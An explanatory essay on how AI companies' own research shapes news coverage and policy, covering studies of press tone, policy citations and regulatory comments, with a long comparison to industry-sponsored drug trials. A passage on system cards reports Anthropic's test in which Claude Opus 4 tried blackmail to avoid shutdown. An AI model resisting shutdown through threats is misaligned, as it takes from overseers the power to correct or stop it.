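Journalists give some AI labs more attention than others. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by the media-monitoring firm Carma, reports that in 12,000 articles from 2025, OpenAI received 22% of company-level AI coverage and Anthropic 4%, despite Anthropic's efforts to present itself as the cautious company. ChatGPT appeared in 36% of the articles. Most of this coverage is presumably product news, but it suggests that a popular product does more for a lab's visibility than a reputation for safety.

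### Tone, and who else is in the story

Journalists who quote a company don't necessarily believe it. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), the most careful recent study of tone, covers 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Grand promises about AI were rare and usually limited to a sentence or two connected to industry people developing the product. Complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common, and over half of the articles mentioned technical limitations.

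"Cautious" is a fair description of this coverage, but it was not hostile. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. The balance varied greatly with whom the reporter had quoted:

| People cited in the article | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
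| No invested people | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Of the 167 articles that cited someone with a stake in the product, 52, or nearly a third, cited nobody else.

A story's subject influences both its sources and its tone, so the table does not isolate the effect of adding a source. A short item on a new product will quote its maker and sound upbeat, whereas an investigation of a harmful system may have no willing source at the company. The *Wall Street Journal*, the most positive of the three papers, also supplied almost half of the articles.

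Reporters can write critically without quoting a critic. Among articles that cited only people with a stake in the subject, 38% of those in the *New York Times* and 7% of those in the *Wall Street Journal* still emphasized costs. Vicsek and colleagues found that the journalists in such cases voiced their own objections.

This study classifies sources as "invested" by their stake in the product, not by their employer. They include university researchers who described systems they were building themselves, and who were also noticeably positive about them. The contrast was much weaker when the articles were sorted by employer instead. Benefits dominated in 51% of articles that cited someone from a company and in 43% of those that cited an expert without company ties, and many articles cited both. Tone thus seems more closely associated with a source's stake in the particular product than with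 the source's employer. Readers of AI news may find it more useful to ask whether the person quoted built the system than whether that person works for a company.

The study appeared in 2026, but the articles it examined all date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT and during a dip in AI coverage. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research that extends to September 2023 and covers one newspaper each from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. That research also found reporting more critical than people had assumed.

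Nielsen reads the literature differently in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He cites a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive evaluations of AI, and concludes that coverage tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims at face value. He also co-wrote the 2018 British study, and most of the work he cites predates the boom in generative AI. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because companies can decide what the news is about while reporters remain fairly skeptical of what the companies say, and elite newspapers may be more skeptical than the rest.

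### Why reporters rely on the labs

Much of journalists' reliance on AI companies comes from lack of time. One British technology journalist told the Reuters Institute that they got at least one email a day mentioning AI. Some of the reporters interviewed regularly wrote stories from press releases, while others strongly denied doing so. Several had to meet traffic targets, which favor familiar topics. A source who has given a quick, usable quote before is also a safer choice than a stranger. Many universities can't match the press offices of large companies.

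Another reporter complained that independent experts were becoming scarce because "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind". This was an exaggeration even then, since 251 of the 300 scholars in the Reuters Institute's sample had no industry affiliation. But a reporter who calls only famous scholars would easily get that impression.

Journalists also favor what is new. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, says coverage lacks follow-up reporting on whether the product worked and whether people adopted it. By the time anyone can answer those questions, reporters have moved on to the next release. This also puts critics of a lab's research at a disadvantage, because their replications and objections can take months and then look like old news.

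Reporters who cover AI disagree about how far to trust the companies. In The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026), Jasmine Sun, who writes about AI for *The Atlantic*, said journalists should accept that founders mean what they say. Sun thinks Anthropic's chief executive believes his prediction that half of white-collar jobs will disappear, though he may be wrong. Ed Zitron, a writer who also works in public relations, replied that the companies are "actively incentivized to mislead you". Both could be right, since journalists need to check even sincere predictions.

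Both AI companies and their critics fund journalism. The Pulitzer Center notes that OpenAI pays for journalism initiatives and signs data agreements with publishers. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained to NBC News about a story on the company's legal threats to nonprofits, because the author's fellowship came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. OpenAI objected to the funding, not the reporting. Neither case is evidence that money changed a story, but readers of such stories seldom know about the funding.

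### Whether the story says that nobody has checked

A reporter can at least tell readers that a claim has not been peer reviewed. The best data on how often reporters do this come from the COVID-19 pandemic. Medical Xpress' *About half of media stories fail to label 'preprint' COVID-19 research* (2021) describes an analysis of more than 450 online stories from early 2020 about 100 preprints. Only about half of the stories described the research as a preprint or unverified. Times Higher Education's *Journalists 'gloss over' preprints' unreliability* (2021) reported that three in five stories acknowledged the uncertainty.

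*Stark Decline in Journalists' Use of Preprints Post-pandemic* (Alperin, Shores and colleagues, 2024) reports that journalists now use preprints much less than they did during the pandemic. Avoiding preprints is harder in AI, where new results often appear only in preprints or on company web pages. Journalists interviewed for a study that Nieman Lab describes liked preprints because they are free to read, but struggled to verify them.

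Labeling research a "preprint" does not, by itself, help readers much. The Publication Plan (2025) summarizes a study in which more than 1,700 American adults read adapted news stories about preprints and then tried to define the word. Only 17% of the general public showed some understanding of it. PLOS adds that only 10% gave a technically accurate definition, and that people whose article had explained the term did no better. *Using Preprint Sources in Science News* (Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment, in which American adults read a report that called COVID-19 research either a "preprint" or a "study". The wording had no overall effect on how credible they found the news or the scientists, though it had indirect effects among those who noticed it.

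There seem to be no such counts for AI companies' own reports. A system card isn't a preprint, and journalists have no common word to warn readers that the company both ran the tests and wrote them up. The 120-page card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, included a test in which the model tried to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Coverage of this test shows how much depends on the individual reporter. A summary near the top of Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) presents such behavior as something "researchers say", without mentioning at that point who employed them. Fortune (2025) explained that the test was "fictional and highly contrived" and had left the model no ethical way out, then added that it still demonstrated a capacity for unethical strategic reasoning.

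Taking a company's findings at face value can produce alarming coverage rather than favorable coverage, as it did in these stories about Anthropic. A few days later, a column in Fortune (2025) praised the company for its openness and raised the possibility that the backlash would discourage others from being as open. A lab that sees a rival get a week of headlines about blackmail after publishing its test results has a reason to publish fewer of its own.

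## How AI company research reaches policymakers

Officials learn about AI research from the news, but companies also bring it to them directly. A finding that enters a government report can influence a law or a budget, and later readers may cite the report without knowing that a company produced the finding.

### Routes into government

US federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone and consider them before deciding. Companies submit evidence and arguments through this process. Their executives and scientists also testify before legislatures, as OpenAI's Sam Altman did before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Legislators can question a witness, but they have little chance of checking a technical answer during the hearing.

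Governments also ask experts to review the research for them. The best-known review is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its January 2025 edition put an asterisk beside references that AI companies had published, and beside preprints with at least half of their authors at such companies. The asterisk shows who did the work, but not whether anyone else checked it.

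Reviews of this kind also use system cards as evidence. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That statement depends heavily on the companies' reports of their own tests.

Experts who advise governments may have industry ties that are easy to miss. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines a well-known proposal for basing AI policy on evidence and reports that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies that the proposal did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded startups such as World Labs and Together.ai. The proposal may still be sound, but a legislative aide would have had to look up each author to learn of these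 interests.

AI company research also reaches government through former employees who take jobs there. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Someone with that background can tell officials how hard each of a lab's tests is to pass, but may also share the lab's assumptions about which risks matter.

### How researchers count policy citations

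Most counts of citations in official reports come from Overton, a database of documents from governments, international bodies and think tanks. Its software splits each document into paragraphs and looks for signs of a reference, such as author names or journal titles. It then searches Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, for a work that resembles the text. The company aims to get at least 98% of its matches right and to find at least 80% of references, according to Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?*

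Policy documents cite very little of the research that scientists publish. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, checked 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019 against Overton's records up to June 2020. Policy documents had cited 3.9% of them at least once, but the share varied greatly by field, type and year:

| Publications | Share cited in a policy document |
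|---|---|
| All | 3.9% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 12.3% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.9% |
| Journal articles | 4.4% |
| Conference papers | 0.4% |
| Published in 2010 | 6.5% |
| Published in 2019 | 0.8% |

AI labs publish mainly computer science, much of it recent and much of it at conferences. Policy documents would therefore probably cite few of their papers even if officials did not care who wrote them. Comparing lab papers with university papers in general would mostly measure differences in field, format and age.

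Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, counted from the other direction and asked how many policy documents cite any research. Of 17.5 million documents, 7.7% did. The share was 4.7% for government documents and 31.0% for those from think tanks. Since governments produced 85.7% of all the documents, their contribution to the 7.7% was about

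0.857 × 4.7% ≈ 4.0%,

or roughly half. The other half of the documents that cite research came from think tanks, international bodies and other groups, many of which can only advise governments.

Overton also misses much of what AI labs publish. It can match only scholarly works that Crossref lists, and arXiv registers its papers with a different agency, DataCite. Overton may still match a preprint that later appeared in a journal under the same title, but a system card or a post on a company's website usually has no journal version. Overton sorts papers by institution using OpenAlex, which by Overton's estimate has affiliations for about 80% of the literature. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, so a search for the company could return nothing even if many reports had cited its work. Overton also leaves out most legislation, and no database can record a paper that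 an official used without citing it.

*Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) used Overton and found that the research cited in AI policy documents came mainly from prominent journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Officials may well prefer such journals, but the gaps in Overton's coverage could also have affected this result, because its software finds journal articles most reliably.

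No study seems to have directly compared how often policy documents cite AI lab papers and comparable academic papers. Figures for social media research cannot answer this question, because the companies, topics and journals are different. A fair comparison would match papers by topic and year and search for their titles rather than their authors' employers. It would also have to account for whether officials already know the authors. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows* (2025), a study of 230,737 papers that international bodies had cited, found that an author's earlier policy citations strongly predicted later ones.

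### What companies cite when they write to regulators

The evidence on what companies send to regulators is better. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate that businesses did.

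This counts against the common worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical literature that nobody else has the staff to answer. It is weaker evidence about AI labs, because "business" covers every kind of company that commented. A lab's blog post would also probably count as a website, the type of source that businesses cited most. Tran and colleagues also excluded supplementary attachments, so a company that attached a study without citing it would seem to have offered no research.

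Businesses did not cite their own work unusually often. Of the works they cited, 15.6% were their own, compared with 40.3% for universities. The paper's discussion section nonetheless describes businesses as the group that most often refers to its own research, which is the opposite of what its table shows. Businesses did stand out in one respect, since 64% of their self-citations were to preprints, compared with 39% for universities. But universities cited themselves so much more that their own preprints still made up a larger share of all the works they cited:

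businesses: 75 / 748 = 10%

universities: 178 / 1,146 = 16%.

Preprints accounted for 41.9% of research citations, and no type of commenter clearly relied on them more than another after statistical adjustment. Tran and colleagues compare this with a 2025 study by Suh and Byrne, which they say found that preprint citation in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. That trend may describe what scholars cite rather than what officials cite. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025), an earlier study of the same subject, counted academic articles about AI and policy that cited arXiv. It did not count government documents.

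It is also unclear what regulators did with the evidence. Tran and colleagues mention a survey in which former US Environmental Protection Agency officials valued comments with data and technical recommendations. They also describe an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment to explain why they rejected it.

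### Two company studies of AI and jobs

Tracing a single study into an official document can show what these counts can't, such as whether officials repeated the study's limitations. Two company projects on work are good examples because governments badly want to know how AI will affect jobs.

*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock of OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that about 80% of American workers had jobs in which language models could affect at least a tenth of their tasks. For 19% of workers, it was at least half. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 counted a task as affected if they judged that a model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality of the work. The estimates cover what is technically possible and do not predict what employers will do.

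Officials can use this paper without citing it. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report, lists nine estimates of AI's effect on the size of the economy. The lowest, a gain of 0.9% to 1.6% over ten years, comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. To calculate it, Acemoglu needed to know how much work AI could affect, and took this from *GPTs are GPTs*. The exposed share came to 19.9% of tasks. A separate academic study suggested that automation would pay for itself in 23% of such cases, so the share of tasks that AI would actually change was

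0.199 × 0.23 ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6%. A paper written largely at OpenAI thus helped to produce the most skeptical forecast in the White House's table, where a reader sees only Acemoglu's name.

None of the nine estimates comes directly from an AI lab. Several come from banks and consultancies, which the Council of Economic Advisers identified as companies. Goldman Sachs, for example, expected a gain of 7% worldwide. The council suggested that the lowest few estimates had already proved too low, because investment in AI had raised GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. But as the council noted in a footnote, money spent on building data centers is different from what AI later adds to productivity, so Acemoglu's estimate could still be right.

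The Anthropic Economic Index measures what people do with Claude, not what a model could do in principle. For the January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) took anonymized conversations from November 2025 and had Claude answer questions about them, such as how complex the task was and whether Claude had succeeded. The results therefore describe users of one company's product and depend on that product's own classifications.

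That same month, the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) drew on an earlier Anthropic study of software development, which Anthropic counts among its Index reports. The assessment cites it for the claim that people use AI agents for automation, rather than for help with their own work, more often than they do chatbots. Anthropic had classified 79% of coding conversations in Claude Code, its programming agent, as automation, compared with 49% of those on its chatbot site. The assessment names Anthropic only in a footnote, and its main text does not mention that the evidence for this claim comes only from programming by one company's customers.

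The UK government's assessment was more careful about the limits of GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on more than 1,300 tasks from the real work of experienced professionals. It reports that the best model's work was at least as good as an expert's in nearly half of cases, but warns that the tasks were precisely specified and self-contained, whereas real work is often more ambiguous. The assessment never mentions OpenAI, and its footnote gives only the first author's name. A reader who recognized the paper might have suspected self-promotion, though the best model in the test was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

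Naming the first author is normal academic practice, and there is no sign that anyone meant to hide the company. But an official who relied on this document could easily miss that firms selling AI models supplied part of the evidence for what the models can do.

For the number of exposed jobs, the UK government's assessment relied on the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which estimated that about 70% of British workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or enhance. The IMF used an index by three academics, Felten, Raj and Seamans, that compares what AI applications can do with the abilities each occupation requires. The government warns in the assessment that researchers have not extensively checked such indices against what later happened to workers. *GPTs are GPTs* is not among the assessment's sources, and its 80% figure measures something different from the IMF's 70%.

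The assessment's evidence on whether AI is already reducing employment came from academics, official statistics and the consultancy McKinsey, and none came from the AI labs. One study of American payroll data found that employment had fallen by 13% among early-career workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. Another, using detailed Danish records, found no measurable effect on earnings or hours. The assessment used the labs' evidence mostly to describe what models can do and how people use them, and relied on other researchers for evidence of the effects on workers. Other governments may use the labs' evidence differently.

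### Evidence, lobbying and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms that could cause it in AI and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around the negotiation of the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people coded each article independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

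The results depended strongly on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum and 3% of the Reuters stories. The "revolving door", in which people move between public office and industry, appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. For example, Cédric O served as France's minister for digital affairs and later became an adviser to the French AI company Mistral and a shareholder in it.

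The coders' first judgments also often differed. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for 35. Discussion can correct oversights, but a different pair of coders might have reached a different total.

Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, so the 249 instances show what journalists reported, not how often companies succeeded. Press releases from their universities, the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* and Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (2026), wrongly describe all 100 articles as coming from around the four events. The team selected only 75 that way, so the error makes the sample look more systematic than it was.

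The study also uses the term "capture" very broadly. One of its most common categories, "elusion of law", includes companies that disregarded copyright or privacy rules, which a company can do without having any influence over the people who enforce them.

Only some of the 27 mechanisms involve research. The list classes lobbying and private meetings as direct influence on policy, and funding research and promoting speculative studies as influence on knowledge and public debate. A lobbyist asks an official to take a position, whereas a study offers reasons that other people can examine. A company may do both by funding a study and sending a lobbyist to present it. The two still need different remedies, such as a public register of meetings to deal with private promises and repeating studies to catch misleading ones.

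A company's prestige can also influence officials even when no research is involved. Birhane and colleagues cite earlier interviews with policy experts that identified "cultural capture through status", in which officials give weight to a company's views because of its standing. This is the clearest case of authority influencing policy, but the news articles Birhane and colleagues sampled were not suited to measuring it.

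### Facts that only companies have

A reasonable reply to these worries is that officials cannot regulate AI well without the companies' help. For example, only Anthropic can directly count what people ask Claude to do. A government that refused all company evidence would know less about how people use AI and would probably learn of changes later. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the firms facing regulation are often best placed to produce the technical expertise regulators need.

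Officials can use a company's data without accepting its interpretation. For example, whether a conversation with Claude counts as automation depends on the definition used, and outside economists with access to a sample of conversations could apply a different one. They would need safeguards for users' privacy, and privacy is also a fair reason for a company not to publish the conversations.

Officials can collect some of the evidence themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute piloted a study of how much AI speeds up workplace tasks, aimed at a representative sample of the country's workforce, and describes it in *AI and the future of work* (2026). Such a sample can include people who have never used Claude, who are by definition missing from the Economic Index. Britain has also set up an AI Economics Institute, which plans to work with industry and academia.

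Officials cannot use surveys of workers to assess a model that a company has not yet released, so they depend on what the developer tells them or allows them to test. Casper and colleagues warn that industries have often called for more evidence to delay regulation until long after it was needed. The danger is greater when the company controls the evidence, because it has a reason not to look for harm if the government will act only once harm is proven.

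## What the drug industry shows about sponsored research

Drug regulators have long relied on evidence from the companies they regulate. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) reports that industry funds an estimated 70% of clinical trials. Governments, universities and rival companies also run trials, sometimes of the same drugs, so researchers have been able to measure how sponsored findings differ from others and how widely other scientists cite them.

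### How often sponsored studies favor the sponsor

The best-known summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017 by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence. They combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the company's product worked (plausible range 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

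Suppose that 50 of every 100 independent trials have favorable results. Among 100 sponsored trials, the number would be

50 × 1.27 ≈ 64,

or about 14 more. With the same starting point, 67 of the sponsored trials would have favorable conclusions.

The reviewers also checked the usual safeguards, such as proper randomization and keeping track of patients who drop out. Sponsored studies did as well as the others, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. Differences in these safeguards therefore can't explain the gap. The safeguards cover how a trial is run, but a company can run a trial impeccably after choosing a question that is likely to produce a favorable result for its drug.

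*Randomised trials in context* describes a study of 546 registered trials in which 85% of industry-sponsored trials had favorable outcomes, compared with 50% of government-sponsored ones. Some of that gap could exist because companies spend their money on drugs that already look promising. Cochrane concludes that sponsorship "leads to" more favorable findings, but comparisons like this one can't establish that sponsorship is the cause.

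### Comparing like with like

A fairer method is to compare trials that address the same medical question. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined eight studies of this kind, with 2,725 trials. They calculated

ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio in company-funded trials / odds ratio in other trials.

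Here a lower odds ratio means a more effective treatment, so a ratio below 1 means that the company-funded trials reported larger benefits. The overall ratio was 0.95, with a range of 0.85 to 1.06, so the difference could be due to chance.

The result changed when Nejstgaard and colleagues considered how much control the company had. The ratio was 1.06, which indicates no exaggeration, in studies based only on who paid for the trial, but 0.88 in studies based on whether the funder could have influenced it. If independent trials found an odds ratio of 0.80 for a drug, trials at high risk of such influence would find about 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70. This suggests that a company's control over the research matters more than its money, though the researchers say the finding needs confirmation.

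Later evidence is mixed. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard and others, describes a much larger project with data on 4,936 trials. The project's preliminary ratio for company funding was 0.90, based on about a fifth of those trials. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates in Cardiovascular Trials* reports a ratio of 1.01, but only 12% of its trials had no industry funding, so it could easily have missed a difference.

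Oostrom made the closest comparison, using trials that tested the same two drugs but had different sponsors. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug's advantage over the other treatment in its trial was 49% larger when its maker was involved.

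The calculation for paroxetine, another antidepressant, shows how this works. In trials that its maker sponsored, 47% of patients on the drug improved substantially, as did 31% on placebo. In other trials the figures were 25% and 23%:

sponsored: 47% − 31% = 16 points

not sponsored: 25% − 23% = 2 points.

Subtracting the placebo figure matters because patients in the sponsored trials improved more on placebo too. The remaining difference is 14 points.

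Sponsorship of these trials was not random, and most of the evidence comes from antidepressants. There were too few antipsychotic trials to show an effect on their own. Still, this design makes it much less likely that the explanation is just that companies have better drugs.

### How a company can get a favorable result

A company can improve its drug's chances before a trial starts by testing it against a less effective drug, and Oostrom found that companies did this. The 49% figure doesn't include this advantage, because it comes only from comparing trials of the same pair of drugs.

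The choice of dose and patients also matters. Oostrom recounts a dispute over St. John's wort, an herbal remedy for depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, paid for a trial that found the herb ineffective against major depression. The researchers criticized earlier, favorable studies for using inadequate doses of the antidepressant. Critics replied that Pfizer's trial enrolled seriously depressed patients, whom even the herb's supporters didn't expect it to help. Both objections are about whether the comparison was fair, which careful randomization can't settle.

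Among trials of the same two drugs, however, sponsored and unsponsored trials used similar doses and enrolled similar patients. Oostrom estimates that recorded features of trial design explain only about 4% of the sponsorship effect, though the range runs up to 45%. Many choices made in a trial are also not recorded.

Unpublished trials seem to explain much more. A sponsored trial was more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well, and this link was weaker for trials without a sponsor. Oostrom estimated that if all the missing trials were available, the sponsorship effect would shrink by about half or by about 90%, depending on how many trials are assumed to be missing. These estimates are rough, but they fit the effect's decline after medical journals began to require advance registration of trials in 2005.

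Companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use for a drug's approval, so researchers can compare the trials companies ran with what doctors could read about them. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* makes this comparison for 105 antidepressant trials. The FDA judged 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. The next table shows how the evidence had changed by the time it reached readers.

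| Stage | Trials that look positive | Trials that look negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials, as the FDA judged them | 53 | 52 | 50% |
| Published trials, as the FDA judged them | 52 | 25 | 68% |
| After authors omitted or switched outcomes | 62 | 15 | 81% |
| After favorable wording in the abstract | 67 | 10 | 87% |

A doctor who read only the abstracts would have thought that nearly nine in ten trials supported the drugs. Ten of the published trials looked positive because researchers left out unfavorable outcomes or replaced the main outcome with a secondary one. In five more, researchers reported negative results but wrote in the abstract that the treatment worked.

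This gap between results and wording also occurs outside antidepressant research. Cochrane found that conclusions matched results 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in independent ones. If they matched in 90 of 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones.

### Papers that company writers draft

In ghostwriting, a company's employee or a hired writer drafts a paper, and academics sign it. Readers then see a university's name on an argument that the company wrote. According to *Medical Ghost-Writing*, estimates of how many studies are ghostwritten run from 11% to 50%. The range is wide because the practice is secret, and most known cases came to light through whistleblowers, court orders or academics who refused to sign. One writer received an outline, references and a list of company-approved phrases. Another had instructions to open the properties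 of the Word files and replace drug company employees' names with those of the official authors.

Readers can often find company involvement in a clinical trial by looking past the first author. Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined 600 trials. At least one author worked for a company in 59% of them, but the first author did in only 4.5%. Company analysts helped analyze the data in 47%. This involvement is not ghostwriting if the paper discloses it, but readers can seldom tell from the first author's name who did the work.

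Funding statements have gaps as well. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, cites a review of five studies that compared the funding sources listed in protocols or registries with those in the published papers. In the median study, the two disagreed in 45% of comparisons. Guidelines now ask for more than the funder's name. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* asks authors to state the funder's exact role in designing, running, analyzing and reporting the trial, and gives as an example a paper that says Merck took part in all four.

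### The case of Vioxx

Several of these problems occurred with rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. American and European regulators approved it in 1999. A Merck trial called VIGOR compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that rofecoxib relieved the arthritis about as well as naproxen and caused roughly half as much serious damage to the stomach and gut, a major drawback of older painkillers.

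But patients on rofecoxib in the VIGOR trial had more heart attacks than those on naproxen, 0.5% against 0.1% according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* The groups were about equal in size, and the rates amount to roughly 20 heart attacks against 4. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Leaving out a placebo can be justified, since people with painful arthritis need treatment. The VIGOR paper suggested that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about four heart attacks in five.

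In 2002 the drug's label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes. In September 2004 a placebo-controlled trial found an increased risk of both, and Merck withdrew the drug that month.

Another Merck trial of rofecoxib, ADVANTAGE, involved ghostwriting, according to Jeffrey Lisse, the first author of the published article. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* quotes him as saying that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, and that "the initial paper was written at Merck" before he edited it. The article left out some participants' deaths. When asked about one death that people inside Merck had debated, Lisse said he had relied on the heart data Merck presented to him.

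Estimates of the harm vary. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites a figure of up to 120,000 heart attacks and similar events in the United States, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives about 100,000 heart attacks and 10,000 deaths. It also accuses Merck of using deans and department chairs to put pressure on some doctors who questioned the drug, often with hints that funding might stop.

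Merck denied wrongdoing in a letter to a medical journal. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006) called any suggestion that the company had acted improperly "simply false" and said its marketing had been balanced and accurate. The short letter does not discuss who wrote the papers or what they left out.

### Whether sponsored trials get more citations

*Characteristics Associated with Citation Rate of the Medical Literature* (Kulkarni, Busse and Shams, 2007) tracked citations to 328 articles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet* for about five years. The table shows how many more citations each kind of article received per year than articles with neither company funding nor a result that favored a company. The figures are adjusted for factors such as topic, journal and sample size.

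| Kind of article | Articles | Extra citations a year | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company funding only | 40 | 3.9 | −6.1 to 14.0 |
| Favorable result only | 34 | 2.5 | −8.2 to 13.2 |
| Both | 42 | 25.7 | 8.5 to 42.9 |

The average article received about 24 citations a year, so an extra 25.7 is a large advantage. Company-funded papers with unfavorable results showed no clear gain, which suggests that a company's name alone did not make doctors and scientists more willing to cite a paper. Companies probably promote the trials that help them sell drugs, but the study did not measure promotion or separate approving citations from critical ones.

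Lundh, Barbateskovic and colleagues (2010), in *Conflicts of Interest at Medical Journals*, compared citations in 2007 to trials that six journals had published in the previous two years:

| Journal | Company-funded trials | Trials without company funding | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 27.7 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| *Archives of Internal Medicine* | 14.4 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| *BMJ* | 9.9 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
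| *JAMA* | 35.7 | 21.1 | 1.7 |
| *The Lancet* | 53.5 | 25.7 | 2.1 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 82.2 | 47.3 | 1.7 |

These averages are unadjusted, and company trials are often larger and more likely to test drugs, both of which attract citations. Among trials published in 1996 and 1997, only those in *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* showed a clear link between company funding and citations.

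Companies also pay journals for reprints, copies of an article that they can hand to doctors. Merck bought about a million reprints of the VIGOR paper. In 2005 and 2006, reprints brought in 41% of *The Lancet*'s income but only 3% of the *BMJ*'s. A former *BMJ* editor reported that a single trial could earn a journal $1 million from reprints. Publishing company trials also raises a journal's impact factor, its average number of citations per paper. Excluding trials with any company support would have lowered the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s impact factor by 15%.

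Lundh and colleagues could not tell whether any of this had influenced editors. But *The Lancet*'s editor has described companies that offered to buy many reprints and threatened to withdraw a paper if the reviewers were too critical. Four of the six journals did not disclose their income from reprints, although medical journals routinely ask authors to disclose conflicts of interest.

Results from other citation studies differ. *The association between research funding status and clinical research papers' citation impact in Japan* reports that 25% of industry-funded papers and 20% of publicly funded ones were highly cited, a difference that could be due to chance. *Alcohol, cardiovascular disease and industry funding* reports that reviews of whether alcohol protects the heart received 21 citations a year if their authors had a history of alcohol industry funding, and 9 if they didn't. Of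 the 600 most-cited trials that Siena and colleagues examined, 68% had industry funding, and 89% of those favored the sponsor's treatment. These percentages can't show that funding brings citations, because the sample didn't include less-cited trials for comparison.

### The case for company trials

Good trials are expensive. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a median cost of $21.4 million for a late-stage company trial, while trials paid for by Britain's public funder of health research averaged about £1.3 million. Many drugs would never have had a large trial without company money.

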